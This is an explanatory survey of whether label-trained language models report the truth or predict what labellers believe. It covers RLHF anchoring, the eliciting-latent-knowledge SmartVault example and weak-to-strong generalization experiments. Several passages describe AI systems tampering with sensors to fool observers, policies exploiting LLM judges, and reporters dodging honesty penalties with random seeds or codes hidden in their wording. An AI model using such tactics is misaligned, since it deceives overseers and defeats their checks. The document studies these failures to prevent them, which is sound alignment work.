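# Do models trained on human labels predict human belief or report the truth, and what happens when a stronger model is anchored to them?

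## Human labels, reference models and two ways to answer a question

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to continue documents from the internet, then adjust it with data from people called *labellers*, such as written answers or verdicts on the model's own answers. A model can fit the labellers' answers either by reporting what is true or by predicting what a labeller would say. These two methods give different results exactly when the labellers are wrong.

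The difference matters more because a model trained on human labels often serves as an anchor for further training. The model being trained may become far more capable than the anchor. It is rewarded for output that a judge approves of and penalized for straying from the anchor. A truthful anchor would keep the model near the truth, whereas an anchor that predicts human opinion would keep it near that opinion, including its mistakes.

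### How labels enter training

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest use of labels. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model to give those answers a higher probability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it as the first step in building InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Until then GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks.

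Labellers then ranked outputs instead of writing answers. They ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learned to give any output a single score for its prompt. The difference between two outputs' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first to the second. The next stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 unlabelled prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs.

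Labellers' opinions therefore reach the final model by two routes, the answers they write and the reward. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be random slips, which tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. *Systematic errors*, which are mistakes that one can predict from the question, remain. If most labellers share a misconception, for example, a model can learn it like any other regularity in the data. Tastes, at least, do carry over between labellers. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

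An older experiment suggests how labellers' shared habits can shape a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise text using 60,000 human comparisons. The models copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries even to reference summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Some may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements capture what anyone cares about.

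### What the reference model is for

A learned reward is dependable only for outputs that resemble the ones labellers compared. A policy that maximises only this reward can drift to outputs that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason training from human feedback typically includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed model. For example, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing book passages in a positive tone, as measured by a classifier of product reviews, and noted that without any restraint the policy would produce incoherent text.

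To restrain the policy, they kept the original model, unchanged, as a *reference model* and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from it. The penalty is a coefficient, beta, multiplied by the *KL divergence* (named after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is expressed in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. The measure is not symmetric. The usual *KL penalty* is calculated on the policy's own outputs, by averaging how much likelier, on a logarithmic scale, the policy makes them than the reference model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy can still pursue reward, but loses some of it for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model. Some developers fix beta, while Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted it during training to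 hold the divergence at a chosen level. Both practices count as *anchoring*.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept the policy's output varied and kept the policy in the region where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, labellers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last use is the one that bears on honesty, because the reference has to supply a quality that the reward does not measure.

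The reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. It can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls anchoring to the fine-tuned model the de facto standard, used for InstructGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and says the field has overlooked the question of which model should be the reference.

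Many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have since dropped the penalty, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 trained with no reference model at all. Lambert's own team found, for an agent that works in a computer terminal, that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set beta, the penalty's weight, to zero. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a carefully designed penalty improved both reasoning and stability. Much of the move away from the penalty comes from the kind of reward used. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, a policy has less to exploit than when a learned model of human approval scores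 it. Anchoring remains important for questions that no program can check, where labellers' beliefs also most influence what counts as a good answer.

The hope that anchoring will keep a policy honest rests on the principle in the title of a paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. If an outcome is very unlikely under the reference, a policy that stays close to the reference will keep it very unlikely. KL divergence suits this purpose better than most measures of distance because it grows large when the policy often does something that the reference almost never does, even if the difference in plain probability is small. So if a reference hardly ever asserts what it has reason to think false, a policy close to it should hardly ever do so either, however much a gullible judge might reward the falsehood. Developers already use references to preserve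 other good behavior. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a method that anchors a model to an earlier, safely behaved version of itself while it learns a new task, and tightens the anchor whenever a critic signals a higher risk of harm.

Experiments give some reason for caution. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which a policy with 8 billion parameters was trained to score well with a language model judge with 14 billion. The penalty's weight ranged from zero to 0.1, and scores from a much stronger judge showed that the policy learned to exploit the original judge at every setting. The reference was the policy's starting point, so the result leaves open how well a reference chosen for its honesty would do.

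Another difficulty is the reference itself. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a trusted policy, such as a person who would never do certain things, from a model that has learned to predict that person. Developers usually have only the predictor. Their paper is about bad actions in unfamiliar situations, but for honesty, even perfect prediction is not enough. An honest person says what they believe, so a perfect predictor of that person repeats their honest mistakes, even if it has information that contradicts them. To serve as an honest reference for anchoring, a model would have to answer from its own information.

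### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this gap with a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate how good the predicted videos look. A model learns to predict those ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

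Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. They give the same good rating to a plan that stops the thief and to one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Yet the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those as well.

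They proposed asking the system questions instead. A second output, the *reporter*, shares the part of the predictor that works out what is going on and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. To train it, people answer questions about scenarios simple enough that they can be sure of the facts. For example, a weak AI might run the vault and make only clumsy attempts at tampering that anyone would notice. They hoped that a reporter that answers correctly in easy cases would also answer honestly in hard ones.

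Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The two nets may be very different. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the diamond among the points and names its location in human terms. A *human simulator* is a reporter that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

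Christiano and colleagues sum up the contrast in two verbs. The direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe, given everything the predictor has worked out. The human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. In the easy scenarios these are the same:

| What happens in the vault | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
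|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like those in the top two rows. If people label these cases without mistakes, both reporters fit the labels perfectly and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Mistakes in the labels would give the simulator a lower loss, because it copies them. Reporters are meant for cases like the one in the bottom row. A search procedure that relies on a human simulator still favours tampering that people cannot see, as it did without a reporter.

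The report also works the definitions out exactly for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Here the predictor assigns a probability *p(h)* to each possible history *h* of the grid, cell by cell. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the changing counts they infer objects: some sit still, some flicker, some travel diagonally. Suppose someone asks how probable it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. In a notation slightly simpler than the report's, the two reporters compute:

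- direct translator: the sum over all *h* of *p(h)* × (1 if *h* contains the object's cell pattern there, otherwise 0)
- human simulator: the sum over all *h* of *p(h)* × (the probability that a person would give to the object after seeing the counts that *h* produces)

Both sums run over the same histories with the same weights, but they differ in the last factor. The direct translator checks the cells, while the simulator uses the answer that a person who has never seen a cell would give. The simulator has access to all the predictor's detailed knowledge, but its answers reflect only what would show up in the counts.

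The same contrast arises without cameras. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues worried that as language models reach and surpass human abilities, it would become less and less clear whether the models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the problem for current models, which may have internal features that track the truth while their outputs suit what the evaluator can observe. A *human-belief predictor* is a fine-tuned language model whose answers follow what labellers believe, including where they are wrong. It does for general questions what the human simulator does for the vault. The labeller's blind spot is often a fact they have wrong rather than a hidden corner of a room.

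### Predicting belief, lying and not knowing

A human simulator that reports the diamond is safe when it is gone is usually not lying. A liar knows the truth and gives a false answer in order to mislead. A human simulator needs no such aim, because it only predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. It can just as easily err in the other direction. If the diamond is safe but a camera fault shows an empty pedestal, the simulator answers that the diamond is gone. Its mistakes depend on the evidence people have, rather than on who would benefit from a false answer.

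A wrong answer can also come from ignorance. If the thief uses a trick that the predictor failed to foresee, the direct translator will answer wrongly too, because it has no better information to translate. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a model had the knowledge and still answered wrongly: it understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of the third is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. An appendix adds a more mechanical sign, a feature inside the computation that reliably varies with the fact in question and that the model needs for its accuracy. "Knowing" here means that the information is present in the model and used in its computation, and does not imply awareness.

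These distinctions are hard to draw from answers alone. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its belief, and that they had no way to infer the belief. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which is a real improvement in truthfulness. But we can't tell from a count of false statements whether a model lacks the fact or has it and reports the labellers' view instead.

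### A question that most labellers get wrong

For example, labellers might be asked whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The true answer is no, because the wall is a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, which makes the wall thousands of times too narrow to see. Many people think the answer is yes. Suppose that 90% of labellers answer "yes", 5% "no" and 5% "not sure", and that a model fine-tuned on their answers gives the same proportions.

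| Answer | Probability under the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| "Yes" (false) | 0.90 |
| "No" (true) | 0.05 |
| "Not sure" | 0.05 |

The figure of 0.90 may be the model's confidence that the wall is visible, or its forecast that nine labellers in ten will say so. Similarly, the 0.05 for "not sure" may reflect some doubt about the wall, or just the expectation that one labeller in twenty will decline to answer. The table doesn't show which reading is right, but the model's answers to other questions can help. Suppose a user asks the same model to work out how wide such a wall would appear from the Moon and what the eye can resolve, and it correctly calculates that nobody could see the wall. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the model has the relevant knowledge and that 0.90 is a forecast of opinion. If so, the model is a human-belief predictor. If it had instead failed the calculation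 and every similar test, the same three numbers would suggest that it shares a misconception with its labellers, though neither case involves any intent to mislead.

Suppose a stronger policy that has the right answer is trained with this model as its reference. The reference makes the truth 18 times less likely than the misconception, so training penalizes "no" much more than "yes". Keeping answers that are unlikely under the reference unlikely in the policy therefore preserves the mistake. Switching to "not sure" doesn't reduce the penalty, since that answer is exactly as improbable under the reference as the truth.

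## Which reporter the training loss favours

In the Great Wall example, the fine-tuned model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of labellers who gave it. Training tends toward this result because it minimises the usual loss. A human simulator therefore achieves a lower loss than a direct translator wherever a model can predict the labellers' mistakes. Where the labellers make no mistakes, other features of training, such as a preference for simpler solutions, determine which of the two the model learns.

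### What minimises the loss

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss*. For each label, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. A confident forecast costs almost nothing if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. Let *p(y)* be the share of labellers who give the answer *y* to some question, and *q(y)* the probability that the model gives to *y*. The average loss on that question is:

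*L(q)* = −Σ *p(y)* log *q(y)*

Subtracting and adding Σ *p(y)* log *p(y)* splits the loss into two parts:

*L(q)* = −Σ *p(y)* log *p(y)* + Σ *p(y)* log [*p(y)* / *q(y)*]

The part without *q* is the entropy of the labellers' answers, which measures how much they disagree. Training the model cannot change it. The rest is the KL divergence between the labellers' distribution and the model's, Σ *p(y)* log [*p(y)* / *q(y)*]. This is never negative, because log *t* is at most *t* − 1 (with natural logarithms), so Σ *p(y)* log [*q(y)* / *p(y)*] is at most Σ *q(y)* − Σ *p(y)*, which is zero. The divergence is zero only if *q* and *p* agree on every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the labellers' proportions.

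This formula does not include the true answer. In the Great Wall example, a model that matches the labellers has an average loss of 0.57 bits per label. A model that gave the true answer, "no", a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05 would have an average loss of 4.11 bits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* reaches a similar conclusion by tracing where labels come from. Someone takes a strawberry from a farm and puts it on a pedestal. Another person sees it, decides it is a strawberry and presses a button. The developers want the model to learn about strawberries, but their data records button presses, so anything that misleads the person at the button also changes the data.

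### Random slips and shared misconceptions

A model can predict its labellers as well as possible and still be more accurate than they are. Suppose each labeller answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and makes random errors on the rest. The best-fitting model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 on every question. Its most likely answer is therefore always true, although sampling from its probabilities still gives a false answer 20% of the time. One label per question can be enough if the model can learn the pattern behind the true answers. It cannot learn to reproduce individual errors, because nothing in a question shows whether its label is wrong.

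Suppose 70% of labellers share a misconception. The best-fitting model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the false answer and so ranks it as the most likely. Hiring more labellers from the same population only brings the model's estimate closer to 0.7.

The labellers' average accuracy does not show which situation the developers are in. Labellers who are right 80% of the time overall might each be right 80% of the time on every question, in which case the most likely answer from a model that fits their labels perfectly is always the truth. They might instead be unanimous on every question and wrong on a fifth of them, and then the model is wrong on the same fifth.

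### Counting the cost of errors

So far we have assumed that the model is free to match any set of proportions. In practice, training reaches some solutions more easily than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called *inductive bias*. We can compare this bias with the effect of errors by measuring both in bits. The loss in base 2 is the number of bits needed to record the labels for someone who already has the model's forecasts. We add to this the number of bits needed to specify the model. A learner biased towards simple models picks the one with the lowest total, so an extra bit of complexity is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by at least a bit. Real training does not calculate this total, but the total gives a sense of how much a few errors can matter.

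Suppose 1% of 10,000 yes/no labels are wrong in ways that depend on the question, and the direct translator always gives the true answer a probability of 0.99, the best fixed confidence for this data. Its loss is 0.0145 bits on each of the 9,900 correct labels and 6.64 bits on each of the 100 wrong ones, or about 808 bits in total. A perfect human simulator also predicts the mistakes, so its loss is almost zero. The simulator therefore has the lower total of loss and description length unless it takes over 800 more bits to specify than the translator.

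If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict them. Both do best by giving 0.99 to the true answer, and the simulator's advantage vanishes:

| Errors in 10,000 labels | Loss of the direct translator (bits) | Loss of a perfect human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 predictable error | 15 | Almost 0 |
| 100 predictable errors | 808 | Almost 0 |
| 100 random errors | 808 | 808 |

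*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case in which one wrong label is enough to favour the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" over the rule "tell the truth", because only the first still fits all the data. The first rule does fit better, but by the count above, one mistake among 10,000 labels gives it an advantage of only about 15 bits. That would change which rule training favours only if the two were already almost equally easy to learn.

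Even an imperfect simulator can have a lower loss than the translator. If it predicts only half of the 100 errors, its loss is about 454 bits, 354 fewer than the translator's. One intermediate solution is a direct translator with a built-in exception, such as giving the popular answer to questions about famous landmarks. If most of the mistakes concerned landmarks, this would avoid most of the loss. The model would report the truth in general but predict human belief about landmarks.

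Collecting more labels of the same quality makes training more likely to favour the simulator. With a million labels and the same 1% of predictable errors, the translator's loss rises to about 81,000 bits, while the number of bits needed to specify each reporter stays the same.

### The margin of error

Christiano and colleagues agree that any human mistake favours the simulator, but they consider mistakes the easier part of the problem, partly because training might produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. The training method would then have to change anyway, and until it does, nobody knows exactly what kind of data the new method will need.

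Christiano and colleagues also expect a good method to have a *margin of error*. If training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so when there were few enough errors. In terms of the count above, suppose that the simulator takes 800 more bits to specify than the translator. Training would then favour the translator with up to just under 100 predictable errors among 10,000 labels, but only up to about 50 among a million. Learning from fewer examples would therefore help. However, they warn that some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter reuse more of the predictor's parameters, may also favour the simulator.

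Another reason for their optimism is that developers can change the loss. Cross-entropy rewards predicting even the labeller's choice of words, so a detailed model of the labeller has an advantage even on questions that everyone answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest generating an alternative answer each time and penalising the model only when a person is confident that its answer is the worse of the two. This loss doesn't penalise an honest answer for unusual wording or because the person is unsure, but it still does when people are confidently wrong, as most would be about the Great Wall.

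This still requires people who are almost never confidently wrong. The report considers an error rate of one in a billion potentially achievable, with great care and with AI critics that point out how a judgement might be mistaken. That may be realistic for questions chosen because people can be sure of the answers, but it is less plausible for general instruction data, which covers whatever users ask.

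Yudkowsky is less hopeful about data quality, at least for very powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues quote his argument that the best possible classifier of the labels will always take the labeller's judgement into account. They think they disagree with him mainly about which part of the problem to work on first. The derivation above supports Yudkowsky on what the loss rewards, but it doesn't show how many predictable errors a careful dataset would contain.

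### When the labels are perfect

If the labels contain no errors, training may still find the direct translator. Christiano set out this hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). A model that does a task well must already understand much of what is going on, and there may be a simple way to put that understanding into words. Answering honestly would then be natural for it to learn. From seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected some training strategy to make sufficiently capable models answer this way.

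He himself was more worried, because predicting what a human would say is also a natural thing to learn. It is especially natural for a model whose main task already involves predicting people, since it can reuse what it knows about them. This applies strongly to language models, which spend most of their training predicting text that people wrote.

One might try to break the tie with questions a human simulator would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws a person might think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer thinks of three others, checks for them and concludes that all is well. A simulation of the observer gives the wrong answer here and a direct translator gives the right one.

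But a reporter could also fit the operator's labels by checking for all 100 flaws. It would be more thorough than the observer but still use only concepts that people have. It would pass every test a human operator could set, yet miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans. Giving the operator AI assistance makes the tests harder, but people may still not understand everything the predictor has learned.

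The thorough reporter doesn't reproduce any real person's opinion. This fits a reading of the problem on which the name "human simulator" is somewhat misleading, because the fault is that the reporter works out answers itself instead of using the predictor. A model trained directly on questions and perfect human answers, with no predictor, would have little reason to learn to predict what people think. It could just work out the answers, whereas predicting people's answers would take the same reasoning plus an extra step. But training on questions that people can answer would not teach it to answer much harder ones, even if it was honest. The predictor is there to supply knowledge that goes beyond the labels, and a reporter that works everything out from the video doesn't use that knowledge.

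On this reading, developers should worry less about whether the reporter is trying to please people and more about where its answers come from. The reading is most convincing when the labels are perfect. If the labels contain predictable errors, a reporter that reasons well for itself will disagree with some of the labels, and the loss will again favour a reporter that predicts what the labellers will say.

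### Simplicity, speed and consistency

If good labels are not enough, developers can add a *regulariser*, a penalty that depends on features such as a model's size or the amount of computation it does. Christiano and colleagues examined several that might favour the direct translator. They rejected a regulariser if they could describe a possible predictor, even an unlikely one, for which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that none of these penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a human simulator.

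The most obvious way to favour a direct translator over a human simulator is to penalise complexity, but this may fail when the predictor is large. The penalty might work because the simulator needs a full model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate, and the translator only has to find each concept in the predictor. But the penalty on the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human's model. If the predictor describes a room in terms of atoms or fields, counting the people in it requires a long chain of definitions. The same can happen in the Game of Life, where the translator must store the exact cell pattern of every object that people recognise, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so it grows more slowly.

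A penalty for computation time also seems to favour the translator, but it may not if the predictor is very large. The translator can look up an answer, while the simulator has to work through the human's whole model of the situation. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even a lookup may take a lot of computation, whereas simulating a person takes the same amount however large the predictor is, if the inferences involved are easy enough.

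Christiano and colleagues found this proposal more promising than the earlier ones because the predictor has already solved many hard inference problems to predict the video, and the translator can reuse the results. If the training set were full of such problems, translation might take less computation than simulation. They could not say how to build such a training set, since the problems must be hard for the simulator but easy for a model that has access to what really happened. For example, an encrypted message might be too hard for both reporters.

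Another proposal is to penalise reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. A direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, whereas a simulator must determine whether the video will reveal the theft, and the predictor computes the video last. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator. But it can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so that nobody can notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter that answers as soon as either the fact or the belief is determined will report that the diamond is safe, even if the thief then steals it.

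Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works only with the predictor it was built for, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it is not. This takes few extra parameters if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be if it applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms.

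Finally, they looked at whether answers were consistent across different questions and situations. In one example, the vault's system repeatedly reads a certain place in the computer's memory, which looks innocuous but helps to corrupt the camera. After this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a real defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People do not know what the action does and consider the two explanations equally likely.

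A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of these cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and its answers show no such tendency to exclude each other. The simulator rarely reports both because it explains each video separately, and one explanation makes the other unnecessary. A penalty for this kind of pattern would favour the translator.

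A more elaborate simulator could look for these patterns and adjust its answers to hide them, but it would need to know where human expectations go wrong. It might learn this from a model only slightly better than the human's, without using the full predictor, and so still need less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They consider their argument far from conclusive, though, and think that some consistency check might give honest answers a large advantage. At the end of the report, they are no longer sure that the problem contains any fundamental difficulty, and Christiano gives roughly even odds that a solution exists for the worst case.

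### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a prize contest for further ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. A human simulator gives the same answer for an invisible theft as for a safe diamond, so several proposals reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

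A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. Suppose people who see the video would think there is a 3% chance that the diamond is fake. The reporter uses the seed to pick one of the possible worlds that people consider consistent with the video, and so reports a fake for about 3% of the internal states. Its answers vary with the state, but whether it reports a fake is unrelated to whether the diamond is fake. This strategy takes little computation if simulating a human does.

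Other entrants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied, for example by helping a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could meet this requirement by hiding a code in its wording. If developers remove differences in wording, the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this harder kind of code could defeat, because it is unclear how often a reporter could use such a code efficiently.

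One prize-winning idea is to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only slightly. A thief might, over a series of attempts, raise a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, faster each time. In the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the video no longer shows it moving. A direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" and would be penalised. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning. The honest reporter would then be the one whose answers change suddenly.

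Another winning idea is to train a series of increasingly capable predictors and adapt the reporter a little each time. This resembles a common argument for optimism, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because this takes only small updates. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and adjusting a translator may remain easier than replacing it with a simulation of a human. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may develop a new way of predicting the world alongside the old one. The translator would then need a new part, and simulating a human might be easier than learning to translate the new knowledge. The reporter could end up translating some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and answering as a human would about the rest.

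### Letting honest answering pay for itself

Christiano had tried another approach earlier in 2021, aimed at models that already contain a lot of information about people. Such a model can simulate a human answer by inferring from its existing information what a person would say. To answer honestly, it seems to need a separate account of how words relate to the world. Christiano illustrated this with a model of the world that takes about a trillion bits to specify. Adding a human simulator takes 1,000 more bits, and adding an honest reporter takes 10,000 more. A preference for simplicity would then favour the simulator by 9,000 bits.

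However, the honest reporter's account of language partly repeats what the model knows about people, because people mostly use words correctly. Christiano wanted to use this overlap to save bits. Training would first specify both reporters and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions, which would take *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, allowing only versions in which the two reporters agree on a set of carefully labelled questions. Very few of the possible ways for people to talk would pass this test, so knowing that the right one passes saves about 10,000 of the remaining *N*/2 bits. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

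In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, first asked whether the problem exists. A detailed model of people contains a lot of information about language, which an honest reporter might reuse. Hubinger found it very plausible that an ordinary preference for simplicity would then favour the two reporters about equally, but he gave two cases in which it would not. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of their words. If it represents their reasoning together with their biases, a reporter that copies this reasoning will copy the mistakes too.

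Christiano then looked for dishonest models that could exploit the new method. The method saves bits for any model that is known to pass a test, and a model could use a different test from the one he intended. For example, the test could require that one part of each input be predictable from another part. This requirement would determine most of the world model, including how people use language, and would save many bits even without an honest reporter. An honest model could use the same test, but agreement between its two reporters would then add little information, so it would no longer save enough bits to offset the extra bits that honesty requires.

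To prevent this, Hubinger considered requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just those in the dataset. That version needs an exception for questions people cannot understand, because an honest reporter should not have to agree with them on those questions. A model could exploit the exception by representing people as understanding nothing, so that the two reporters never have to agree. Hubinger called this the problem of "humans with rocks for brains" and thought it essentially fatal unless developers can identify questions about basic facts without relying on how the model represents people.

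Even if the method worked, it would only remove the simulator's advantage. Christiano proposed favouring the honest reporter by adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong, with answers from a slower and more careful process. A simulator of the ordinary labellers would fail on these questions, but a simulator of the careful process would not, so the proposal also depends on that process being harder for a model to describe. Training would still penalise the honest reporter for contradicting any predictable mistake in the careful answers, so Christiano wanted labels with no errors that the model could recognise.

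## How much strong models copy the errors of those who label for them

With unlimited data and training, a model that minimises the usual loss would copy every systematic error in its labels. In practice, developers fine-tune on limited data and stop after a few passes, so how much a model copies has to be measured. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) started this line of research at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones. The larger models usually became more accurate than their labellers, which the paper calls *weak-to-strong generalization*. But they also copied some of the errors, and they improved on the labeller by almost nothing when its answers were trivial to predict.

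### A small model as the labeller

Burns and colleagues were interested in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They replaced the people with a weak model because they could then choose how weak the labeller was and check every answer. Their language models came from the GPT-4 family and had learned only to predict text. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. Each experiment compared three models:

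- The *supervisor* is a small model that learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples.
- The *student* is a larger model that learns the task only from the supervisor's labels.
- The *ceiling* is a copy of the larger model that learns from correct labels instead.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers. Each term below is a model's accuracy on test questions with known answers:

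*PGR* = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one side experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the images correctly. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it gained 7.6 points over AlexNet out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42. The newer model had learned from unlabeled images, so it can't have been recalling classifications it had already seen.

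The language models' results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 text classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

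Of these tasks, the preference task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels are also only people's choices, so a student that recovers more of the gap has become better at predicting people, but not necessarily more truthful.

### Shared mistakes

To see how much the students copied, Burns and colleagues measured *agreement*, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task.

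The students' progress during training also suggests copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. It could not have memorised examples it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best point raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the text datasets and about 5 on the preference task. These gains measure the damage, but the method isn't usable in practice because finding the best point requires correct labels.

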